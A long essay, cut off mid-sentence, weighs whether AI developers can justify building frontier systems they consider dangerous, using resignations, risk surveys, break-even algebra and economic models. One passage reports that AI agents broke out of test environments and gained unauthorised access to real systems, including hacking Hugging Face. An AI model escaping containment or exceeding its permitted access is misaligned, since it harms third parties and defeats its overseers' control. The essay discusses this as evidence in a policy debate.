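# Can AI developers justify building systems they believe to be dangerous?

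## Building a technology one believes to be dangerous

Many of the people who build frontier AI, the most capable AI systems, say that it could cause a catastrophe, and some say that it could cause human extinction. In September 2026, two researchers at Anthropic, a leading developer, publicly described that danger in nearly the same terms but made opposite choices about their own work.

Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned on 8 September. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, with only the last few months at Anthropic, according to paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). Coxon wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all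 intellectual tasks. "Self-improving" refers to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend and what is acceptable to others (alignment), answered the next day. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that people at the company "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the next decade, but stayed at Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that Hubinger also said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Two more Anthropic researchers called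 Coxon's account "broadly accurate", and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, by paddo's account.

So Coxon and Hubinger largely agreed that the danger exists. Their disagreement may come partly from their jobs. Coxon's work made models more capable and Hubinger's aims to make them safer, and a person can consistently think that a company should not be training such models and that somebody should be working on their safety while it does. The rest of the disagreement seems to be about what alternatives were possible. Coxon thought that trying to solve alignment at speed would require "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available", and he lacked that confidence. He was optimistic about agreements among American companies, and he thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making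 models more capable. He wrote that his former colleagues believe that nobody else will act responsibly and that they must therefore do it themselves. That belief fits Anthropic's hope for a "race to the top", in which its example leads rivals to adopt safer practices.

### Why developers think the danger real

Their fears are mostly of two things, losing control of the systems and people misusing them.

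Developers try to give a model its aims through training rather than explicit code, then judge from its behaviour whether the training worked. That judgement gets harder as the model becomes more capable than the people judging it, so developers can be satisfied with present systems and still be alarmed about later ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger, posting as evhub (2025), thought most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about the future. Automated research would make the problem worse by leaving less time to notice and correct mistakes. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that AI capability might accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems.

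For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. The academics doubted explosive growth more than the researchers at AI companies did. Company researchers may see more of what is coming, or people who expect explosive growth may be more likely to join these companies.

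In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI firm Hugging Face. The security experts in Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* saw the record as a reason for tighter oversight, not panic. That seems a fair reading of the incidents, which prove that containment can fail but are little evidence of what a far more capable system would do after escaping.

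A model that is aligned in the narrow sense of doing exactly what its user asks can still be misused, because it will also help a user who asks for a weapon. MIT Sloan's summary of a study of 272 experts gives the examples of people using AI to hack systems, design bioweapons and deploy autonomous weapons. It also lists the centralisation of power as another route to mass harm.

### How large they think it is

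Hubinger's figure is not unusual in his field. In a video recorded by the nonprofit Palisade Research, Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Alex Turner, formerly of DeepMind, put the risk at one in three over ten years at a summit in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity*. Sceptics suspect that such talk helps to sell the product. Coxon denied that it was a "marketing stunt", as did the employees in the Palisade videos.

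The wider profession has given lower numbers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One question was about the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for the species. Among the 1,321 people who answered that version of the question, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Half the group answered 5% or less, so the higher mean implies that a minority gave very high numbers.

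Researchers dispute how much these surveys are worth. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich doubted that most respondents "are performing a careful risk analysis", and another researcher, who had ignored her invitation to take part, suspected that the people who reply are those keen to be heard. Who chooses to take part can greatly affect the results. When the audience at a public event at Harvard answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey, their mean answer before the event began was 50.5%, and the organisers attributed much of the difference from the survey's result to who had chosen to come.

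Experts in the study that MIT Sloan summarised judged 24 categories of risk separately. Even assuming the world adopts pragmatic mitigations over the next five years, they thought five of the categories were each more than 10% likely to lead to catastrophe (University of Queensland, 2026). The harms they considered included financial and societal ones, such as authoritarian takeover, so their percentages are not directly comparable with Hubinger's. Neil Thompson, who directs the MIT FutureTech research group, said that risks at that level would be intolerable in nuclear power and aviation.

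Nobody can measure these risks, because there are no past cases to count. But a developer's own estimate is especially important in judging whether it is ethical to build, because the developer acts on that estimate. The problem would remain even if the estimate were much too high, since someone who divided Hubinger's figure by ten would still think there was a one in a hundred chance of everyone dying within a decade.

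By the autumn of 2026, more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, according to Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. That majority combines people who want a halt with people who want a slower pace, and the two groups would ask quite different things of a company. Their view also concerns the whole field, and a researcher who wants everyone to slow down can still think it right to keep working at the frontier while nobody is slowing down. Many of the employees who signed the July statement are presumably in that position, since they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing progress.

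### What the question asks

A justification is a reason that makes an act permissible, all things considered, while an excuse only lessens the blame for a wrong act. Someone who breaks down a neighbour's door to pull a child out of a fire has a justification, and bystanders ought to help. If he did it while delirious, he would have only an excuse, and bystanders ought to stop him.

The defences that developers offer can often serve as either a justification or an excuse, and it is easy to confuse the two. The claim that rivals would build the technology regardless may be a justification if it means that the world is safer with this company in the race than without it. It is an excuse if it means that the pressure to join was more than most people could have resisted. *Pacing the Frontier* describes each company as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Such pressure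 is at most an excuse by itself. A developer with a justification may carry on, but one with only an excuse ought to be looking for a way to stop, and governments have good reason to help or force it to stop.

Causing harm is also different from being to blame for it. A careful driver who hits a child running out between parked cars has caused an injury but done nothing wrong. The engineers who designed faster chips, and the mathematicians whose methods AI training relies on, will have contributed to whatever frontier AI eventually does, but few people would blame them. Someone can also be to blame without causing harm, as a man is if he fires a rifle over a crowd and hits nobody. Philosophers use the term risk imposition for exposing other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. Coxon accuses both companies of this.

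The right choice given the facts can differ from the right choice given one's beliefs. The philosopher Frank Jackson gives the example of a doctor who has three drugs for a patient with a minor complaint. Drug A will certainly relieve the complaint without quite curing it. One of B and C would cure it completely and the other would kill the patient, but the doctor cannot tell which is which. Given the facts, the best choice is whichever of B and C is the cure. Given what the doctor knows, guessing between them would be wrong even if the patient recovered. The only decent choice is A, even though the doctor knows it is not the best of the three.

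By the same reasoning, if people build superintelligence expecting a one in ten chance of extinction, they will not be proved right because everybody prospers, or proved wrong by a catastrophe if the odds really favoured building it. A developer would object that the doctor has drug A in the cabinet and nobody else is about to treat the patient, whereas a company that holds back may only leave a rival to guess between B and C. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether developers have any option like drug A.

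### Foresight, negligence and disbelief

If beliefs matter in this way, companies that do the same thing may be to blame for different things. Suppose three companies train identical systems with identical safeguards, and each company's system later kills a great many people.

At one company, the leaders foresaw the risk, estimated it at 10% and went ahead. If they had no adequate reason for consciously running that risk, they were reckless in the legal sense. They cannot plead ignorance, but unlike the other two companies, they can say that they weighed the danger and found a reason to accept it.

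At another company, nobody seriously considered the danger, although the warnings were public and a reasonable person in that business would have looked into them. This is negligence, which people usually blame less than recklessness because nobody chose to endanger anyone. But a negligent company cannot argue that its care made the race safer, because it took no such care, and any safety benefit from its presence would be due to luck.

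The leaders of the remaining company considered the arguments and sincerely rejected them. If they had good reasons, they may be blameless, no matter how disastrous the act was given the facts. Sincerity alone is not enough, since someone who holds a belief because it is convenient, or who has never tested it, is close to negligent.

In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) gives a detailed case for disbelief. He argues that existing systems which improve algorithms or rewrite their own code do so towards objectives that people supply, and that they come nowhere near a self-sustaining growth of general intelligence. He compares the problem with the attempt to make life from ordinary chemistry, where seventy years of work have produced many of the components but no self-sustaining process. He calls predictions that AI will soon kill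 everyone irresponsible. A developer who held this view could give reasons for it, unlike the negligent company. But these are only reasons to doubt runaway self-improvement, and a model could help somebody design a pathogen without improving itself at all. The developer would also need to check the reasons regularly. Klainerman himself records that OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, on the day that Coxon resigned.

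Coxon's complaints about his two employers match the distinction between negligence and recklessness. At OpenAI, he wrote, many people "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". At Anthropic he thought the stakes "well-understood", so his charge is that the company is going ahead knowing the danger. It would be perverse to conclude that Anthropic should have thought about the danger less, since ignorance is a poor excuse for a company that could have learned of the danger by asking. Frontier developers have had little claim even to ignorance since 2023, when the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a public statement, which Klainerman quotes, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

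The hard case is therefore the developer who foresees the danger and builds anyway. Some defenders of that choice argue that a careful developer at the frontier lowers the total risk, and others that the expected benefits outweigh it. Some critics argue that no one may impose such a risk on people who have not consented to it, whatever the benefits. Others argue that every company that joins the race makes it more dangerous. A fifth position is that building can be justified and still be a wrong the developer has to answer for.

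## The case that a careful developer lowers the total risk

A developer who believes that AI could kill everyone can still argue that the world is safer with their company in the field than without it. The argument depends on what would have happened if the company had never existed. Proof that the company's own systems are dangerous does not refute it, because the systems others would have built instead may be more dangerous.

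### Anthropic's founding argument

Dario Amodei moved from biology to AI in 2014, hoping to speed up the search for treatments, and soon wondered whether he should be working in the field at all. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls coming to think that the chance of disaster depends on the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, though some people saw it as fixed. Several groups could build powerful AI, so the risk would depend heavily on how carefully they trained a model, how well they could see what it was doing, and whether they would hold it back when something looked wrong. A company that did these things well, and led others to do them, could reduce the overall risk "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist".

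Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) described two errors to avoid. He argued that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, and that building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic's "middle way" was to build carefully, succeed commercially and get companies to compete on safety. He has also written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

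OpenAI's founders reasoned in a similar way. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the message. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to be effective, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". The founders of DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, sought influence from inside a larger company, and got Google to promise an ethics board when they sold it the firm in 2014.

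The developers claim that a careful company can reduce the danger through its research, its example to rivals, its influence on the law, and its chance of building powerful AI first.

### Research that needs the strongest models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is the fullest statement of the research argument and gives four reasons for studying large models. The most serious problems may arise only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods do not work on small models. Researchers need to see how a method's success changes as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of that is likely to come only from studying them.

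One of their examples is Constitutional AI, in which developers train a model to follow a written set of principles. A small model cannot apply such principles well enough to test whether the method works. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what is happening inside a model, is a weaker example because some of its early successes came from small models that a university could have trained. Amodei often cites it, though. In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations in early 2025, he pointed out that Anthropic had funded this research for years when it had no commercial value and had published all of it, which is good evidence of commitment.

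This route justifies building only if neither weaker models nor access to someone else's strong model would be a good substitute. Other developers must also use the results, and the results must come before the systems that need them. In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the 2023 essay, Matuschak complained that the essay never explained why other companies would take any notice of Anthropic's safety work.

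Amodei later said that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because studying the alignment of the models of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls the models of 2026 "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If so, a company that wanted to do alignment research in 2026 had good reason to be near the frontier. But training anything stronger was also less urgent, because researchers could spend longer studying the models they had. Amodei roughly agrees, and now wants the industry to slow down.

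In OpenAI's version of the argument, the strong model does the research. The company's first stated goal in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September 2026, is to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on the alignment problem. This could make safety research much faster, but people would have to trust the automated researcher before they had solved the problem it was built to help with. A system that can do alignment research can presumably do capability research too.

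OpenAI also treats release as a kind of research. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (OpenAI, 2023) proposed releasing weaker systems early, so that nobody would have only one chance to get a very powerful one right. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) traces this policy of "iterative deployment" to GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI had needlessly worried about releasing in full. The policy works if the failures of weak systems resemble those of strong ones and are small enough to survive. GPT-2 is poor evidence for that, because it was far too weak to fail in the ways people now fear.

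### Practices that rivals copy

Amodei calls the second route the "race to the top", by which he means showing that responsible practices are possible and using market pressure to bring them about at other companies. He rejects the common reading of the phrase as building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

The pressure comes largely from recruitment. Many of Anthropic's recruits, he writes, chose the company because of some responsible practice. He asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. Once a few have, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

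At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei gave the example of the responsible scaling policy, a company's promise to apply stricter security and safeguards as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic modelled its policy's levels on those that laboratories use for handling pathogens. A model reaches the third level if, for instance, it could enable an unskilled person to do work with biological weapons that would otherwise require a doctorate in virology. Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy, and Amodei said the others followed within a few months.

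Other developers did publish similar policies, but it is hard to know how much Anthropic influenced them, because the British government was also asking developers for safety policies that autumn, before its AI summit in November 2023. A company can also revise or break its policy after publishing it.

So the race to the top works if rivals can see the practice, compete for the same people and customers, and copy its substance. The practice must also be good enough to be worth copying, and Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who writes at length about AI risk, doubts that it is in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He likes the recruitment tactic, though he worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic will exaggerate how much they care about the practice. His main objection is that what Anthropic counts as the top is still "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. If all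 the leading companies adopted the same inadequate safeguards, the race to the top would have spread them as intended, but most of the danger would remain.

### A voice in law-making

Governments consult the companies that build the technology, and a developer with successful products can tell them that a proposed rule is workable. This lowers the risk only if lawmakers give the developer's advice more weight than they would give the same people if they worked outside the industry, and the developer uses that influence to support rules that protect the public, including rules that cost it money.

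In 2025, some American politicians tried to block state regulation of AI without putting a federal law in its place, and Amodei publicly opposed them. In his November 2026 essay, he wrote that a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states may exceed, and that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits. Those positions could cost a leading company a lot, which is some evidence of good faith. The wording of the bills that a company lobbies for would be better evidence.

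A second example is Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators, outside experts who would work inside a company with nearly the access of an employee. Anthropic committed to this in September and had begun working with such evaluators by November. By then, he said, a White House accord had recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei is sincere but thinks that all of his proposals benefit Anthropic, partly because they would require competitors to do what Anthropic already does. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Karpf replies that the government requires banks to accept these supervisors, under threat of huge fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators, and argues that an expert who sits among Anthropic's staff, does similar work and earns a fifth as much will eventually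 apply for a job there. He expects the relationship to resemble the one between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the auditor that approved Enron's accounts before the energy company collapsed.

That is a strong objection to voluntary evaluators but a weaker one to Amodei's full proposal, because he wants governments to impose the requirement on other companies and has since made it one of five principles for legislation. A rule that suits Anthropic can still be a good one. But Karpf's suspicion matters, because if a developer's influence also helps keep out stricter rules that somebody else would have written, the benefit of this route is smaller than the developer thinks and could even be negative.

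### Being first

The last argument, which Altman makes in his email, is that if someone is going to build the most powerful system, it should be someone careful. Amodei relies on this less than his critics suppose, but he does write that authoritarian states must not build it first. He also expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly.

A lead is useful only if the leader uses some of it to work on safety. In late November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The company would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones, according to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). A company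 that was well behind would find it harder to delay training like this. But six weeks is very little time to make progress on a problem for which Hubinger says the company has no plan.

The argument also assumes that being first changes the outcome. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities a country would have to lead in, by how much and for how long, and why anyone assumes that the leader would still control a system powerful enough to be decisive. The same questions apply to companies. A careful company that reaches a capability three months before a careless rival helps only if it uses those months to make the rival's system less dangerous.

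The company also has to be right about which developer is the careful one. In 2016 Musk feared that DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, could create an "AGI dictatorship" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people do). DeepMind's founders had themselves worried about the dangers of AI. *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016*, published by Tom's Hardware, suggests that DeepMind's success was a major reason for founding OpenAI. Amodei and his co-founders left OpenAI at the end of 2020 because they felt that its leaders were not taking safety seriously enough. By 2023 Musk was also competing with Altman, and each hoped to build a superintelligence aligned with human interests (Hagy, 2023). At least three times, people who feared AI judged the existing developers unfit and added another company to the field. One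 of these companies may have been the careful exception, but they cannot all have been.

In its Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and start assisting it, if that project came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. Altman did not repeat the promise in his 2026 statement of principles, which refers more loosely to periods of collaboration with other developers.

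### The break-even condition

A little algebra shows how these claims fit together. Let *o* be the risk of catastrophe if only the others build, and *c* the risk if the careful developer also builds and gets there first. Let *p* be the chance that it gets there first if it builds. It also changes the risk whoever wins, by speeding up the field and spreading safer practices. Let *a* be the risk added by the extra speed minus the risk removed by the safer practices.

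If the careful developer stays out, the risk is *o*. If it builds, the risk is

*pc* + (1 − *p*)*o* + *a*, which equals *o* − *p*(*o* − *c*) + *a*.

Building therefore lowers the total risk only if *a* < *p*(*o* − *c*).

Suppose the risk is 20% if another developer is first and 10% if the careful developer is first, and the careful developer has a 30% chance of being first. Then *p*(*o* − *c*) is 0.3 × 10, or 3 percentage points. If the careful developer's presence adds 1 point of risk, the total falls from 20% to 18%. If its presence adds 4 points, the total rises to 21%, even though its system is half as dangerous as anyone else's.

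| Case, with *o* = 20% throughout | *p* | *c* | *a* | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a little danger | 0.3 | 10% | 1 | 18% |
| Adds more danger | 0.3 | 10% | 4 | 21% |
| Unlikely to be first | 0.1 | 10% | 1 | 20% |
| Only slightly safer than its rivals | 0.3 | 18% | 1 | 20.4% |
| Never first, but spreads much safety | 0 | – | −2 | 18% |

Nobody knows the real numbers, but these invented ones show that being more careful than one's rivals is not enough to lower the total risk. They also show that a developer with no chance of winning could still lower it if *a* were negative, as it would be if the race to the top worked well.

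Anthropic's 2023 essay sets out three possibilities for how hard alignment is, and the condition gives a different answer for each. If alignment is easy, both *o* and *c* are low, and it matters little who builds. If it is hard but achievable, careful work could make *c* much lower than *o*, and the case for building is strongest. If it is practically impossible, *c* is about as high as *o*, so a careful developer gains nothing by being first, and any extra speed makes matters worse. Anthropic says its job in this last case would be to raise the alarm, and that it should act as if the case may be real until it has sufficient evidence otherwise. It is hard to follow that policy and also be confident that the company's presence helps. Anthropic's best reply is that its research is how people would find out whether alignment is practically impossible, and that its warnings would carry weight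 because it would be giving up so much by making them.

Even where the argument succeeds, a very large risk remains. The favourable example still has an 18% chance of catastrophe, and the chance would be 10% even if the careful developer were certain to be first and added no danger at all. The argument gives one company a reason to build if it assumes that others will build anyway. A government that could stop all of them would have no reason to accept that assumption, and would compare the 18% with a much lower risk.

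### Speeding up the field

Amodei concedes the main difficulty, which is that the race to the top works better for a leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". In the condition's terms, a company cannot raise *p* without affecting *a*. In the example, raising the chance of being first from 30% to 50% lowers the risk by 2 points. Doing so would be a mistake if the spending and stronger models it required pushed rivals into adding 3 points.

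Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic is leading other companies both to race towards superintelligence and to be safer. He would prefer it to set its example from second place. Amodei accepts that the race to the top works to some extent from second place, though less powerfully. A company in second place is also less likely to reach superintelligence first, so the disagreement is partly about how much being first is worth. Bauschard doubts that it is worth much, and anyone who agrees should find second place attractive.

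Anthropic can point to some restraint. By 2023 it was generally not publishing its research on making models more capable. It had trained the first version of its model Claude by the spring of 2022 and held it back for about six months, according to Amodei, partly because it did not want to start a race. OpenAI then released ChatGPT and the race started anyway. One could infer that Anthropic adds little speed, since others will go ahead whatever it does. But a developer with rivals that close behind also has too short a lead to take much extra care, so it cannot consistently claim both that it adds little speed and that its lead improves safety.

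Matuschak also complained that the 2023 essay did not discuss incentives, although the founders, funders and employees would all have strong reasons to accelerate. Amodei answers that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, and that its record "validates the overall strategy". The sacrifices are evidence about Anthropic's motives, but they cannot validate its strategy, because that would require knowing how the field would have developed without the company.

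OpenAI has offered the bolder reply that some acceleration is good. According to *Planning for AGI and beyond*, many at the company thought it safest for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly. They wanted to avoid a "compute overhang", a stock of computer chips larger than the best current systems can use. If AGI arrived after such a stock had built up, developers could suddenly run far more powerful versions of it. If it arrived earlier, a shortage of chips would slow progress and give people time to solve safety problems as they appeared.

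*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* separates two premises that this argument needs, that a slow transition is safer and that an early start makes one more likely. Both could be true without making an early start the safest choice, because the time lost before the transition might have been worth more than a slower transition. The premise that an early start would avoid a large stock of chips is also much less plausible now. Altman wrote in 2026 that OpenAI was buying huge amounts of computing power and wanted to make it far cheaper, so the company is helping to build that stock. Amodei reports that progress has been drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because recursive self-improvement is beginning. AGI may well be arriving soon, but there is little sign that the transition will be slow.

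### The climb to Armageddon

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* that safety work may make things less safe, contrary to what both sides have assumed so far. They ask the reader to imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not prevent the fall, so giving it to her means she will die instead of breaking a few bones.

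The argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will occur. The three philosophers suggest counting as a failure any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

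It follows that people should not provide the safety measures. The paper presents this as a puzzle, in which plausible premises lead to an implausible conclusion, and leaves readers to decide which premise to reject. If the argument is right, a careful developer's safety work counts as an increase in risk in the break-even condition, because each accident it prevents allows the whole industry to go on to something more dangerous.

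Most developers would reject the first premise. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks very small, though never zero. Even a small risk adds up if it recurs, and a steady 1% chance of disaster each year comes to about 63% over a century. But if the chance starts at 1% and halves every year, the total never reaches 2%. So failure is certain only if safety does not keep improving fast enough.

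Cappelen and colleagues doubt that AI can be made reliably safe, because every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people. Safety also requires ever greater precision, whereas almost any careless use of great power does damage. If developers use AI to improve safety, its power to harm may grow along with its power to protect, and disaster could follow if the power to harm is greater even briefly. These are reasons to expect that perfect safety is out of reach, but they do not come close to showing that disaster is certain. If disaster is not certain, preventing a failure may mean that it never happens, and the argument becomes a comparison of probabilities, like the break-even condition.

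The third premise is true of only some kinds of safety work. The work most like chalk is a technique that makes models both better behaved and easier to sell, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Anthropic's 2023 essay describes a long-running debate about whether this "really" was safety research. Anthropic thinks it was, because later techniques build on it. Research that reveals a hidden danger is more like telling the climber that the rock above her is loose, and delaying training is like keeping her where she is. Cappelen and colleagues allow that fixing handles to the rock could be a good idea, since she could also grab them as she fell. The argument therefore gives a careful developer good reason to prefer some kinds of safety work to others, but not to give up safety work altogether.

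Another reply is that people learn from falls. The philosophers answer that if chalk is a bad idea on one climb, it is a bad idea on every climb. Yet nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and Amodei still gives the incident as one of his two reasons for wanting the industry to slow down. This suggests people can learn from failures far smaller than 10,000 deaths, as OpenAI assumes in its policy of early release. The incident also supports part of the philosophers' case, because a developer that had quietly prevented every small incident would have removed one of the best reasons for caution.

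Someone could also accept all of this, expect a catastrophe, and still say that building AI is worth it for what it would do for people before then. Cappelen and colleagues call that a gamble, since an AI that could cure cancer could also create a terrible virus. This is a different defence, because a developer who relies on it doesn't need to claim that building AI makes anyone safer.

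## The case that the expected benefits outweigh the risk

A developer can also defend building AI without mentioning rivals. AI could cure diseases and end poverty, and people are dying while they wait for it. Building it might therefore be worth a considerable risk of catastrophe even if the developer had no rivals and could stop whenever it liked. Decker argues in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* that everybody alive is going to die anyway and that only very advanced AI could plausibly prevent this, so extinction is "simply the shuffling up of deaths which were already going to happen".

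### The hoped-for benefits

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". It would be millions of copies of a model smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields and at least ten times as fast as a person. He guesses that it could make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years.

He reasons that progress in biology comes largely from a few discoveries, perhaps one major one a year, and is limited by a shortage of talent. The same researchers tend to make many of these discoveries, often years after they became possible. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei doubts that AI could speed things up much more than this, because cells and animals take time to grow and many experiments have to wait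 for the results of earlier ones. Clinical trials are slow too, though he thinks this is largely because most new drugs barely work, whereas regulators approved the Covid vaccines in nine months.

Amodei expects medicine developed with AI to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, cut cancer deaths by 95% or more, cure most mental illness and double the human lifespan to about 150 years. He also lists poverty among the five areas where AI could do the most good. In September 2026, he still believed that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. He wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

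These are guesses about a world in which, as Amodei says, "everything goes right". They seem more plausible for discovering treatments than for getting them to people, since many people now die of diseases that doctors already know how to cure. Amodei also thinks that many of AI's benefits are probably inevitable, because market forces are so strong, whereas people's choices can greatly change the risks. That weakens the defence for a company with rivals, because if somebody else would produce the same cures a year later, the company can take credit only for producing them a year sooner. The full benefits count only in deciding whether anyone should build AI.

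### How much risk faster growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones calculates how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. In the simpler of his two models, each year of using AI raises everyone's consumption by *g* and has a probability *δ* of killing everyone. Jones sets *g* at 10%, five times the usual American growth rate, and starts with *δ* at 1%. A third parameter, *v*, is the value of a year of life divided by a person's annual consumption. He starts with *v* at 6 because economists' usual figures value a year of an American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times the average American's annual consumption.

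Another year of AI then gives people a gain worth 10% of their consumption. It also gives them a 1% chance of losing something worth six times their consumption, which is a cost of 6%. They should go ahead, and continue until the gain and the cost are equal:

*v* = *g*/*δ*

In this example they should stop when *v* reaches 10. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for another dollar. How fast it rises depends on how quickly extra consumption stops mattering to them, which Jones represents by *γ* in a standard formula for the value of consuming an amount *c*:

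*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*¹⁻ᵞ/(1 − *γ*), or *ū* + log *c* when *γ* = 1

Being dead counts as zero, and the constant *ū* makes being alive better than that. When a person's consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much to them if *γ* is 1, a quarter as much if *γ* is 2, and an eighth as much if *γ* is 3. If *γ* is above 1, *u* never exceeds *ū*, so even infinite wealth has only limited value.

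How long people should use the AI depends heavily on *γ*. If it is 1, they should use it for 40 years, by which time they will be 55 times richer but will have run a one in three risk of extinction. If it is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If it is 3, they should accept only a 2% risk. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should not use the AI at all, because *g*/*δ* is then 5, which is below the starting value of *v*.

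In Jones's other model, AI poses a risk of extinction only once, when people adopt it, and may also make people live longer. Without AI, consumption in the model grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting for four possible outcomes.

| *γ* | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
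|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With *γ* at 3, even infinite consumption would not justify an extinction risk above 2.6%. Halving the death rate raises the limit to more than 25%, because it gives people more years of life, which is what extinction would take away.

Many economists assume that *γ* is above 1. If it is 2 or more, growth alone would not justify a risk like the one in ten that Hubinger fears. Jones bases his figures on the average American, but notes that people in poor countries might reasonably accept more risk because extra consumption matters more to them. For everyone else, the case for taking the risk depends mostly on the medical benefits.

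### Humanity as a patient

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on someone with severe heart disease, whereas critics often compare it to Russian roulette. The patient will probably die within months without the operation. They may die on the table, but they may also live for many more years. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom argues that everyone alive is in something like the patient's position. He deliberately considers only the interests of people who already exist.

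Suppose that people have an average of 40 years left, and that superintelligence would reduce everyone's annual risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it still raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

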